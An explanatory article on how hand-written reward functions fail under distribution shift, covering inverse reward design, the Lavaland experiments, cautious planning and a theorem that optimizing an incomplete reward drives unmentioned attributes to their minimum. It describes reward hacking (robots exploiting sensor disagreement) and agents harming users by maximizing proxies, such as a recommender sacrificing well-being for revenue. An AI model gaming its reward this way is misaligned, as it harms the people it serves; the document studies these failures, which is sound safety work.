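# Judging where a designed reward can be trusted when conditions change

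## Designed rewards, design environments and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for what it does. A rule called the reward function produces the score. In many systems, a person writes this rule by hand, tests it in a few situations, and then has the agent maximize its score in situations nobody tested. Such a reward function can be sound in the situations its writer tested and worthless in others, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

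Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise them and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never considered but would have wanted it to avoid. The perception system has had no examples of lava and returns a meaningless label. The reward function scores that label as it would any other, and the robot may drive straight into the lava.

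### The decision problem and its two rewards

Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, the robot's possible positions on a particular map) and a set of actions (drive north, south, east or west). Its transition dynamics specify the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and its reward function assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

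A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. Later rewards usually count for less: a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected return. The formalism takes the reward function as given, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, but a person has to supply it.

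One simple form of reward is a weighted sum, r = w·φ, where φ is a list of features (measured properties of a state or a trajectory) and w is a list of weights, one per feature. Suppose the features are four yes-or-no indicators, for dirt, grass, target and lava. Alice sets the first three weights to 0.1, −0.2 and 1, the values that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used in one test, and leaves the lava weight at zero. A dirt cell has φ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and scores 0.1, while a lava cell has φ = (0, 0, 0, 1) and scores 0. If the robot has no lava indicator, its classifier has to label lava as dirt, grass or target, and the cell scores 0.1, −0.2 or 1 depending on which label the classifier happens to choose.

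Writing a reward of this form requires deciding which properties to score and how heavily to weight each one. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) give non-experts a procedure for making both decisions. The person starts with a description of the task in ordinary language, works out the basic objectives, and derives measurable variables from them. An algorithm then selects a subset of the variables as reward terms, and the person's answers to questions about which outcomes they prefer determine the weights. Even this careful procedure gives no weight to a variable that nobody thinks of.

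The designed reward, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the function that a person wrote and gave to the agent. The true reward is the function that would score outcomes as the designer wants. The agent never observes the true reward, and the designer cannot simply write it out.

The design environments are the situations the designer had in mind or tested while writing the reward, which for Alice means maps of dirt, grass and a target. The deployment environment is where the agent acts on the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of reward design, in which the designer believes the agent will work in a certain world and picks a designed reward so that an agent optimizing it in that world earns a high true reward. By that standard, Alice designed her reward well.

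The design environments include assumptions about how the agent will behave, as well as about the terrain. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that people who write rewards by hand usually imagine some distribution of behaviour and choose a reward that captures the goal under it. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving.

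### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the design and deployment environments in the states, the features, the dynamics or the way reward arises. Researchers have used the term for several different things. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, try to clarify it by dividing a single step of interaction into five mechanisms. The environment draws a starting state, a sensing mechanism turns the state into an observation, the policy as implemented turns the observation into an action, the dynamics produce the next state, and a reward mechanism produces the reward. On their account, a shift occurs only if at least one of these mechanisms changes. For example, if obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, replacing that rule with random moves is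 a shift, but the obstacles' changing positions under the original rule are not.

To illustrate, they take a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal and alter one mechanism at a time. To produce new states, they move the agent's starting position from the bottom side of the grid to the right side. They count a map's layout as part of the initial state if it is already in place when the episode begins, so in their terms Alice's lava is a shift in the initial-state distribution.

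For features, they shift the agent's field of view by one cell along both axes, so the same position yields a different picture. With a feature-based reward, features that always agreed in the design environments may also disagree in new ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give their robot two sensors, each of which labels the terrain. Both sensors label dirt, grass and target correctly, so a reward built on either one produces the same scores. But one sensor labels lava as grass, and the other labels it as target. Both sensors work as they did during design, but the design environments contained no terrain on which they disagree. This case therefore also fits most naturally under new states in the taxonomy, and checking the sensors for faults would not reveal the problem.

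In the grid, the dynamics change when the stationary obstacles start to move. For Alice's robot, the dynamics would change if rain turned the dirt path to mud and the command to drive north sometimes failed to move the robot.

In the reward test, the movement penalty changes from −0.0001 to −0.1, the penalty for hitting an obstacle from −10 to −1, and the reward for reaching the goal from +10 to +1. The penalty for a step therefore rises from a hundred-thousandth of the collision penalty to a tenth. Because a designed reward is a fixed formula, this kind of shift can enter outside the laboratory through the formula's inputs. For example, a delivery robot might earn a point when a receptionist presses a button to confirm a parcel. If the receptionist at a second site presses the button at every visit, even when there is no parcel, the same actions in the same states earn different rewards.

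The remaining mechanism, policy implementation, includes rounding an agent's action scores so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This does not change the reward function, but it can change where the agent goes.

Performance under one kind of shift is a poor guide to performance under another. Of the five changes, the moving obstacles were the one that the learning algorithm DQN handled best and PPO, another standard algorithm, handled worst. DQN scored 0.84 and PPO 0.39 on the study's adaptation scale, which runs from 0 to 1. These scores are averages over five runs that varied widely, so I would not rely on the smaller gaps between algorithms.

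The experiments also measure how well an agent keeps collecting a given reward after a shift, which is separate from whether that reward was still the right one to collect.

A shift can also be invisible. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that begins 70% of its episodes on the left and 30% on the right, with a camera that reports its side correctly. Then the odds swap, so the agent begins on the right 70% of the time, and the camera simultaneously starts flipping its picture. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so anyone who logged only its output would see no change, at least until the agent moved and the picture went the wrong way.

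### Two sorts of uncertainty

When the robot reaches lava, its uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that evidence could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much the robot learns. The robot has aleatoric uncertainty about whether its wheels will slip on a particular muddy step, and epistemic uncertainty about how often wheels slip on mud in general. Its uncertainty about Alice's opinion of lava is also epistemic, but resolving it takes a different kind of evidence than learning about mud does.

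The line between randomness and ignorance depends on the model one is using. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face better than chance, so part of what looked like randomness would be ignorance.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that the common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that shrinks with more data, fails unless it specifies which data. The paper's example has two regions and a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In region 0, the labels are fair coin flips independent of the bit. In region 1, the label equals the bit. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1. No amount of additional data from region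 0 reduces the uncertainty of that prediction, but a single sample from region 1 eliminates it.

Young's proof concerns a case he constructed, and it does not establish how common such cases are. Alice's maps fit the pattern closely, however. More test drives on lava-free maps would give the robot no information about what she thinks of lava, but it could find out by asking her one question. Young also shows that uncertainty falls when a small share of the data comes from the other region, but n samples barely reduce it unless that share is at least roughly 1/n. If one map in a thousand contained lava, a designer who tried a hundred maps would have about a 90% chance of seeing none.

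### Coverage and occupancy

Coverage is the extent to which a dataset, or a set of design environments, contains the states and actions that a policy would reach, so it depends on the policy as much as on the data. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish gaps in coverage from distribution shift because learning can change an agent's policy so that it reaches unfamiliar states, even when the environment has not changed. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the link between speed and commute time held for human-like driving in the traffic simulator, but broke down in the same simulator once the self-driving cars optimized average speed.

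The term "coverage" is used mainly in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. Poor coverage there means missing data. A designed reward has no missing entries, since it returns a number for lava as well as for dirt. Laidlaw and colleagues accordingly treat the two settings as fundamentally different, since the difficulty is limited data in offline learning and a wrong reward function in their own setting.

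To say how much a gap in coverage matters, one needs to know how much time a policy spends in it. The occupancy measure supplies this. It is the share of time that a policy spends in each state and action, with later steps discounted. For states alone the formula is

μ(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + …],

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Some papers, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) among them, leave it out, which multiplies every entry by the same constant and so does not affect comparisons between policies.

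Suppose a robot moves in a made-up world with three states, dirt, lava and target, and a discount factor γ = 0.9. It starts on dirt and stays at the target once it gets there. Under one policy, the robot follows the dirt path, where at each step it has a one-in-three chance of reaching the target and otherwise stays on dirt. Its discounted share of time on dirt is 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 0.25, where 0.6 is the two-in-three chance of staying on dirt times the discount of 0.9. The remaining 0.75 is at the target. Under the other policy, the robot crosses the lava. Assuming it survives, it is on dirt at step 0, on lava at step 1 and at the target from step 2 onward, so the shares are 0.1 for dirt, 0.09 for lava and 0.81 for the target.

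| State | Share of time, dirt path | Share of time, shortcut | Designed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lava | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | −10 |
| Target | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

The return is the sum of each state's share multiplied by its reward, so a constant reward of 1 gives a return of 1. Under the designed reward, the dirt path earns 0.775 and the shortcut earns 0.82, so an agent that optimizes that reward takes the shortcut. Under the true reward, the dirt path still earns 0.775, but the shortcut earns −0.08. The reversal comes entirely from one state, which takes up 9% of the shortcut's time and none of the dirt path's.

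The maps Alice tested had no lava, so every policy she could have watched had zero occupancy on lava. Her true score for lava could have been −10,000 or +10, and her tests would have come out the same. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy reward allows for this. It requires only that the designed and true rewards correlate over the states and actions that some reference policy visits, and lets them differ by any amount elsewhere.

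For any state the agent might reach, one can ask whether the designed reward gives information about what the designer wants there. The reward for dirt does, because if Alice had disliked dirt, she would have seen the robot drive along it in her tests and changed the weight. The reward for lava would have been 0 whatever she thought of lava, so it gives no information about her preference.

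## What the design environments reveal about the true reward, and what they leave open

If the reward has the form r = w·φ, we can use a little algebra to work out which weights Alice's tests could have corrected and which they could not.

### Comparing routes

Let Φ be the list of feature totals along a route. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the route's return is w·Φ, where w is the list of reward weights. A robot choosing between routes A and B compares w·Φ(A) with w·Φ(B), so its choice depends only on w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)). Suppose Alice changes the weights by v, and v·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) is zero for every pair of routes on the map. Every route's return then changes by the same amount and the robot behaves as before, so Alice has no reason to prefer the old weights to the new ones.

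Alice designs a reward with four features: steps on dirt, steps on grass, whether the robot reaches the target, and steps on lava. Her weights are (−1, −3, 10, 0). One of her test maps offers a route that stays on dirt, with feature totals (6, 0, 1, 0), and a shorter one across the grass, with (2, 2, 1, 0). The first scores −6 + 10 = 4 and the second −2 − 6 + 10 = 2, so the robot keeps to the dirt, as Alice wanted. A lava weight of −50 would not have changed either score, because neither route crosses lava. In deployment the robot finds a route with totals (1, 0, 1, 3), which scores 9 with a lava weight of 0 and −141 with a lava weight of −50. If the dirt route is also open, at a score of 4, the robot crosses the lava when the weight is 0 and takes the dirt route when it is −50.

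This test leaves more than the lava weight open. The two design routes differ by (4, −2, 0, 0). Both reach the target, so the target weight doesn't affect the comparison, and Alice could have set it to −10 without seeing any change, as long as the robot had to take one of the two routes. The dirt and grass weights matter only through 4w_dirt − 2w_grass. Adding 5 to the dirt weight and 10 to the grass weight doesn't change that quantity, but it gives (4, 7, 10, 0), which rewards the robot for each step on dirt or grass, and more for grass than for dirt.

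| Route | Totals | Score with (−1, −3, 10, 0) | Score with (−1, −3, 10, −50) | Score with (4, 7, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design: dirt | (6, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 34 |
| Design: grass | (2, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Added to the design map: dirt loop | (10, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Deployment: lava | (1, 0, 1, 3) | 9 | −141 | 14 |

Adding a ten-step dirt loop to the test map would expose the reward that gives points for walking, because Alice would see the robot take the loop. Adding more dirt loops would never expose a wrong lava weight. In general, n routes on one map give at most n − 1 independent differences, and with four features, it takes four such differences to test every direction in which the weights could be wrong.

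Alice sees which route the robot takes, but not the margin by which that route won, which the table shows. She can therefore confirm only that 4w_dirt − 2w_grass is positive. With the dirt weight at −1, any grass weight below −2 satisfies this condition.

As a result, a feature can be present in the design environment and still go untested. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) describe a different Alice, who writes a reward for a flight-shopping agent. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). The best choice in her test set is a $7 nonstop flight. With a weight on price alone, the agent picks a $6 flight, so she adds a penalty of 5 per stop. The agent switches to the $7 flight, and she makes no further changes. She never thinks of red-eyes, because the agent never wrongly picked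 one, and from the next set of flights it buys a cheap red-eye that she doesn't want. The test set did contain a comparison that bears on red-eyes, between the $6 flight and an $8 daytime flight, but both lose to the $7 flight and Alice looks only at the winner.

### Sensors that always agree

The same difficulty arises when features vary together. Suppose the reward contains a term a·s₁ + b·s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the readings of two sensors that label the terrain. If the sensors agree on every design map, the term equals (a + b)·s₁, so moving weight from a to b doesn't change how any two routes compare. The tests determine the sum a + b, but not how Alice should have divided it between the sensors.

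How the weights are divided between the sensors can matter a great deal in deployment. In the two-sensor version of the lava problem in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the designer, Alice, writes the reward on the sensor that mistakes lava for the target. A target cell scores 10 points and a grass cell −3, so a lava cell scores 10. It would have scored −3 if Alice had happened to write the reward on the other sensor, and 3.5 if she had split the weights evenly. Only a cell on which the sensors disagreed could have distinguished these three rewards.

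### Treating the designed reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this reasoning into a probability model, which they call inverse reward design. Its one substantive assumption is that a designer tends to write a reward to the extent that the reward leads to good behaviour, by the true reward, in the design environment. Write w̃ for the designed weights, w* for the true weights and M̃ for the design environment. The likelihood of the designed reward is then

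P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the list of average feature totals that a robot collects when it follows w̃ in M̃. The number β expresses how good the designer is at the job. At β = 0 she picks a reward at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one that produces the best behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, a probability for each candidate true reward w in light of what she wrote:

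P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability assigned to w before seeing the designed reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃′) over all the rewards the designer could have written, where φ̃′ stands for the totals each reward would have produced.

On the map with two routes, let β = 1 and suppose that half the rewards Alice might write lead to the dirt route and half to the grass route. If her true weights are (−1, −3, 10, 0), the dirt route is worth 4 to her and the grass route 2, so the formula gives a chance of e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 0.88, that she writes a reward leading to the dirt. If the true weight on grass is −0.5 instead of −3, the grass route is worth 7 and the chance falls to 0.05. Seeing a reward that leads to the dirt therefore multiplies the odds that the grass weight is −3 rather than −0.5 by about 19.

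For lava the same calculation gives 0.88 whether the true weight is 0 or −50, because no reward Alice could write produces a lava step on that map. The posterior over the lava weight therefore equals the prior. This assumes that the prior treats the weights as independent. If people who dislike grass also tend to dislike lava, evidence about grass is also evidence about lava. The target weight cancels too, because both routes reach the target and so the same factor appears in exp(β w·φ̃) and in every term of Z(w). Without the division by Z(w), the posterior would favour any true reward that gave high scores to every route, and Alice's choice would imply that she valued the target enormously.

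Z(w) also makes the method computationally demanding, since each term in the sum requires working out how a robot would behave under another reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. One replaces the full sum with a sum over a random sample of rewards. The other sums over all possible trajectories instead, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from observed behaviour. In effect, the robot works out what it would do in the design environment under w̃, treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers which rewards would explain the demonstrations.

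Testing on several maps narrows down the true reward by an amount that depends on the maps. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, define an environment's feasible reward set as all the rewards that produce the desired trajectory there, within some tolerance. On Alice's two-route map, this set contains every w whose grass weight is below twice its dirt weight. In one of their experiments, 80 people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for sets of five grid maps, trying to reproduce a route shown on the screen. People took less time on maps with large feasible sets. Maps with small feasible sets, and sets of maps whose feasible sets overlapped little, led to lower regret on new maps, where regret is the gap between the best possible true reward and the true reward obtained. Getting the desired route on an easy map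 is therefore poor evidence that the reward is correct.

Ratner and colleagues also let designers write a separate reward for each map and combine the rewards by multiplying their likelihoods. In studies with 30 people on grid maps and 60 on a simulated robot arm, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the maps, and the result had 69.8% less regret. The participants copied a route they could see, so the studies did not test what happens when a designer forgets something.

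A designer can reveal more about the true reward in a single environment by also comparing options that would never be chosen as the best overall. Mindermann and colleagues have their algorithm pick a small set of candidate rewards and ask the designer which is best. In the flight example, it offers two rewards that both ignore layovers, one of which leads to the $6 flight and the other to the $8 daytime flight. Alice's answer shows that avoiding a red-eye is worth more than $2 to her. They tested the method with a simulated designer on problems with 100 flights, each described by 20 random features. Small sets of candidates, even randomly chosen ones, led to better choices on new flights than standard inverse reward design after as few as five questions. They also note that, like standard inverse reward design, their method cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the design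 environment, as lava is.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a family of grid maps called Lavaland, based on the example of Alice's robot. They generated the maps at random, with neighbouring cells tending to have the same terrain. Design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that took the designed reward literally with robots that inferred a posterior over true rewards, using one of the two shortcuts for Z(w), and then planned cautiously. They recorded the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

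Two versions of the task gave the robot ready-made indicators for terrain. In the side-effect version, it had one indicator each for dirt, grass, target and lava, although no design map contained lava. In the exploit version, which the paper calls reward hacking, it had the two sensors from the earlier example, with three indicators each. The experimenters drew the designed reward at random in both versions, so the literal robot gave lava an arbitrary weight. This models a weight nobody thought about fairly well, but a weight somebody chose less well. The inferring robots avoided lava in the side-effect version, and in the exploit version they went less often to cells that looked like the target to only one sensor.

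The other two versions removed the indicators, since a real robot rarely has a sensor for something its designer forgot. Each cell instead gave the robot 50 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean and spread depended on the terrain. As in Alice's original reward, the intended scores were 0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and 1 for the target. In the raw-observation version, the experimenters sampled 1,000 examples of these three terrains and fitted a linear regression to predict the scores from the 50 numbers. In the classifier version, a program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward scored the label.

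The results with raw observations were essentially the same as those with indicators. This may be because a route's expected totals are a combination of three average vectors, one for each familiar terrain, so apart from noise the design maps test the reward in at most three of the 50 directions. Lava's average vector can have a large component in the other 47, where rewards that penalise lava are as likely as rewards that do not.

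The classifier version was much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because there was a fair chance that the classifier would label at least one lava cell on the map as target. The inferring robots did worse because they had to use a linear reward over the 50 raw numbers to explain behaviour that came from the classifier's yes-or-no labels, and they also had to recover the uncertainty about that reward. The classifier version is probably more common in practice, since people usually write rewards in terms of things like "grass" and "target" and rely on a perception system to find them.

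Entering lava is a one-sided measure, because a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The experimenters also chose their planning method by comparing several on the side-effect and exploit versions, which would tend to inflate the results they reported on those two versions. They did not use the versions without indicators to make that choice, so the raw-observation result is better evidence.

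### Planning for the worst sampled reward

A posterior over rewards does not by itself keep a robot off lava. When rewards are linear, a route's expected return over all candidate rewards equals its return under the average weights. If the prior for lava centres on 0, the average lava weight is 0, so the lava route scores 9 again and the robot crosses. Dylan Hadfield-Menell made this point in an interview with Filan (2021), adding that, as far as the robot knows, the unfamiliar cell could as easily be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold. Filan replied that the carpet seemed to be a question about dynamics, and the two agreed on a clearer example, in which the robot can cross lava safely but people will want to touch it afterwards and will burn their hands.

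Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the route whose lowest score across the set is highest. Suppose the set contains two rewards, with lava at 0 and at −50. The dirt route scores 4 under both, the lava route scores 9 and −141, and the robot takes the dirt. But adding 200 to every route's score under the second reward changes no behaviour that Alice could have seen, so the inference cannot rule it out. The dirt route then scores 4 and 204, the lava route 9 and 59, and the robot crosses the lava. To keep such constants from affecting the choice, the planner measures each sampled reward from a common reference point. Measured from the dirt route, the lava route scores +5 and −145, and the robot stays on the dirt. Measured from the lava route, the dirt route scores −5 and +145, and the robot crosses, because it leaves the reference only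 for a route that scores higher under every sampled reward. The reference thus determines what the robot does when the sampled rewards rank the routes differently. If it is the starting position, the robot tends to stay put, and if it is the average feature totals from the design maps, the robot looks for routes like the ones it took there. The drawback is that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would walk past a pot of gold if Alice had never tested one.

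The need for a reference was not obvious in advance. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely, and that he took a long time to trace the failure to the constants. In the tests that followed, measuring from the design maps' average totals worked best. The authors attributed this to the similarity between design and test maps. Test maps usually still had a route much like the old ones. They expected the best reference to vary with the situation.

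Two other choices set how cautious the robot is. The first is whether the planner looks for the worst reward over a whole route or separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, because a different reward can be the worst one at each cell. It was also considerably more robust in the tests, probably because it needs only one sampled reward that penalizes lava, while the whole-route version needs a single reward that captures the worst case for every terrain at once. The second choice is the number of samples. More samples make the robot more cautious, because the lowest of 10 draws from a bell curve falls on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 1,000 about 3.2. Hadfield-Menell accordingly describes the worst case over a sample as a stand-in for Value-at-Risk, a finance measure that gives a low percentile of the possible outcomes.

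A planner can subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the average value, and the multiple explicitly sets how cautious it is. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner on a small grid knows every tile's reward almost exactly, except for one tile whose prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After the learner updates its estimates, going through that tile is worth 8.0 on average and going around is worth 5.2, so a planner that uses the average goes through. Subtracting two standard deviations cuts the value of going through to 2.7, and the planner goes around. Subtracting one would cut it to about 5.35, and the planner would still go through if the detour's value stayed close to 5.2. The route can therefore depend on the multiple, which the demonstrations do not supply and someone has to choose.

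Filan asked why worst-case planning should be preferred to maximizing expected reward, which is what standard decision theory recommends. Hadfield-Menell answered that caution makes up for knowledge missing from the prior. Real environments contain catastrophes and dead ends, but a symmetric bell curve over the lava weight makes a disaster and an equally large windfall equally likely. One could build the asymmetry into the prior, but that requires specifying how bad the disasters are and how often they occur. On this view, worst-case planning is a heuristic, and how well it works depends on whether the unfamiliar things in the deployment environment are more often harmful than beneficial.

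### What the designer wrote on purpose

The likelihood in inverse reward design depends on the designed weights only through φ̃, the feature totals they produce in the design environment. If Alice's maps have no lava, a designed reward with lava at −50, 0 or +50 yields the same posterior. Ignoring the lava weight is reasonable if Alice left it at its default, but much less so if she knew that some robots would go to Hawaii, had no lava to test on, and set the weight to −50 as a warning.

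With worst-case planning, ignoring that warning often does no harm, because the robot avoids lava anyway. Ignoring Alice's scores does harm in other cases. If she also gives +5 for charging stations, which none of her maps contain, the robot discards the bonus and steers around the stations. Or suppose it has to cross either lava, which she scored at −50, or a puddle, which she scored at −2, and her maps had neither. The planner treats them the same because they have the same prior, although Alice scored lava as worse.

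*Inverse Reward Design* compares its method to pragmatics, the study of how listeners interpret an utterance in light of what the speaker could have said instead. This analogy counts against the assumption here. On hearing that some of the apples are red, people infer that not all of them are, since otherwise the speaker would have said so. A listener who reasons this way would wonder why Alice wrote −50 when 0 would have produced the same behaviour in all her tests, and would conclude that she had something in mind. The model has no such step, because it gives Alice no reason to prefer the shorter reward when two rewards behave alike.

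One reply is that the problem lies in the list of design environments. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that M̃ can include situations a designer had in mind as well as the ones she ran. He also said the model omits something important, which is that designers choose their test environments deliberately, often to convey what they care about. If Alice pictured lava when she typed −50, a map with lava belongs on the list. Suppose it offers the dirt route (6, 0, 1, 0) and the lava route (1, 0, 1, 3). A lava weight of −50 sends the robot along the dirt and a weight of 0 sends it over the lava, so the weight she wrote now counts as evidence. The evidence is still coarse, because with the other weights held fixed, the dirt route is better whenever the lava weight is below about −1.7. The posterior can separate −2 from −50 only if the imagined maps include a case where the difference would change the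 route, such as one lava step against a forty-step detour.

This repair asks designers to record the cases they thought about along with the cases they ran, which takes less work than building a lava map. It does not address systematic bias. The model treats Alice's errors as random, and the paper lists systematic bias among the topics for later work. A designer who always underrates rare hazards will leave them out of the imagined cases too.

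Another way to fill the gap is to use a more informative prior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues informally that a learner that looks for a simple reward, or one with few nonzero entries, will probably learn something close to the true reward if true rewards are likely to be of that type and its model of how rewards lead to behaviour is accurate enough for them. The preference for few nonzero entries would be disastrous for Alice's robot, because the reward with the fewest nonzero weights that explains her tests gives lava a weight of 0, and the learner would hold that value with some confidence. A prior of this kind can settle an untested weight only by assuming that the designer doesn't care about features her tests left out.

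### True rewards outside the prior

All of these methods choose among the rewards that the prior allows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design cannot work well unless some allowed reward is close to the true one. Their example is a Lavaland in which the robot sees only the red, green and blue values of each cell.

Their maps show the target in yellow, grass in green and lava in red. In RGB values, yellow (1, 1, 0) is the sum of red (1, 0, 0) and green (0, 1, 0), so any reward linear in colour must score the target as the sum of lava and grass. If the target is worth 10 and grass −3, lava must be worth 13, and no choice of weights can make it −50 without changing the value of the target or the grass. Design maps that settle the values of target and grass therefore also settle the value of lava. The sampled rewards then all put lava at about 13, so even the worst of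 them favours it, and the cautious planner walks into the lava for the same reason that the literal one does. Uncertainty in the posterior protects the robot only where the allowed rewards disagree.

Mindermann and colleagues observed the same effect in an experiment. They gave the simulated designer a true reward with quadratic terms, so it scored combinations of features as well as single features, and asked questions only about linear rewards. When the inference allowed for quadratic rewards, the answers were enough for it to do well on new problems. When it assumed that the true reward was linear, it ended up with a narrow posterior and high regret. In such a case the spread of the posterior gives no warning, and the robot would need another signal, such as a detector that flags red cells as unfamiliar.

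## Why optimizing some variables drives the unmentioned ones to extremes

Alice's robot crosses lava because the lava lies on a short route. If the robot gained nothing by crossing it, her failure to mention lava would rarely matter. An incomplete reward does harm when the agent can score more by giving up something the reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled this tradeoff in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and worked out when it makes the designer worse off.

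### A reward over some of the attributes

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the designer cares about. The true reward U(s) is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C(s) measures the resources a state uses and also increases with every attribute. Each attribute i cannot fall below a floor bᵢ.

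The designer can change the world only through a robot. The designed reward Ũ depends on J of the L attributes (J < L), leaving the other L − J unmentioned. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the robot moves the world along a continuous path through possible states and, in the long run, brings Ũ arbitrarily close to its highest possible value.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. Because user attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer writes a reward that adds up only revenue and engagement quality.

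Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), showing posts in chronological order, which gives high diversity and well-being but little revenue. Suppose also that the recommender raises the two mentioned attributes together, lowers the two unmentioned ones together, and always uses the whole budget.

| State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Designed reward | True reward |
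|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true reward rises to 20, the highest any state can achieve, and then falls below its starting value, while the designed reward rises throughout. This happens because each further gain in revenue reduces diversity by more than the last. With the sum of squares fixed at 100, the diversity lost per point of revenue gained equals the current revenue value divided by the current diversity value. This rate is one seventh at the start, one at (5, 5, 5, 5), and seven at (7, 7, 1, 1).

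The worst of the damage comes in the last row of the table, where moving from (7, 7, 1, 1) to the end of the path adds only 0.14 to the designed reward and takes 1.86 off the true one. A recommender that stopped at 99% of the highest possible designed reward would have left the designer no worse off than at the start.

### Why the unmentioned attributes end at their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 applies to any continuous designed reward that increases with each attribute it mentions. If the optimization converges to a state s*, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

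To prove this, suppose that some unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor at s*. Lower it by a small amount ε, which leaves it above the floor. Since C rises with every attribute, the new state uses fewer resources than s* did, so there is some slack. C is continuous, so the robot can spend the slack on raising some mentioned attribute j by a small amount δ and still satisfy C ≤ 0. The designed reward ignores k and rises with j, so

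Ũ(s* − εe_k + δe_j) > Ũ(s*),

where e_k and e_j are one-unit steps in attributes k and j. The state s* therefore did not have the highest designed reward, which contradicts the assumption that the robot ends up at the highest one.

The proof depends on the mentioned and unmentioned attributes drawing on the same resources. For example, lowering well-being has to free something that the recommender can use to increase revenue. If an unmentioned attribute used no resources that the others could use, the robot would have no reason to lower it. Designers of a real system can therefore ask, for each thing the reward leaves out, whether the agent would gain anything by using it up. Alice's robot gains a shorter route by entering lava, but it would gain nothing by repainting a fence.

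The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the true reward rises with the attributes the designer mentions. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem therefore covers rewards based on something that merely correlates with what the designer wants. If Alice cares only about x but rewards y because the two usually go together, maximizing y drives x to its minimum whenever they compete for resources, and the correlation disappears.

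### How bad the loss can get

Driving the unmentioned attributes to their minimum values is not always harmful. Neth gives an example with two attributes, a budget x + y ≤ 5, a true reward of x + 2y and a designed reward of y alone. Each unit of budget adds 2 to the true reward when put into y but only 1 when put into x, so putting the whole budget into y maximizes both rewards.

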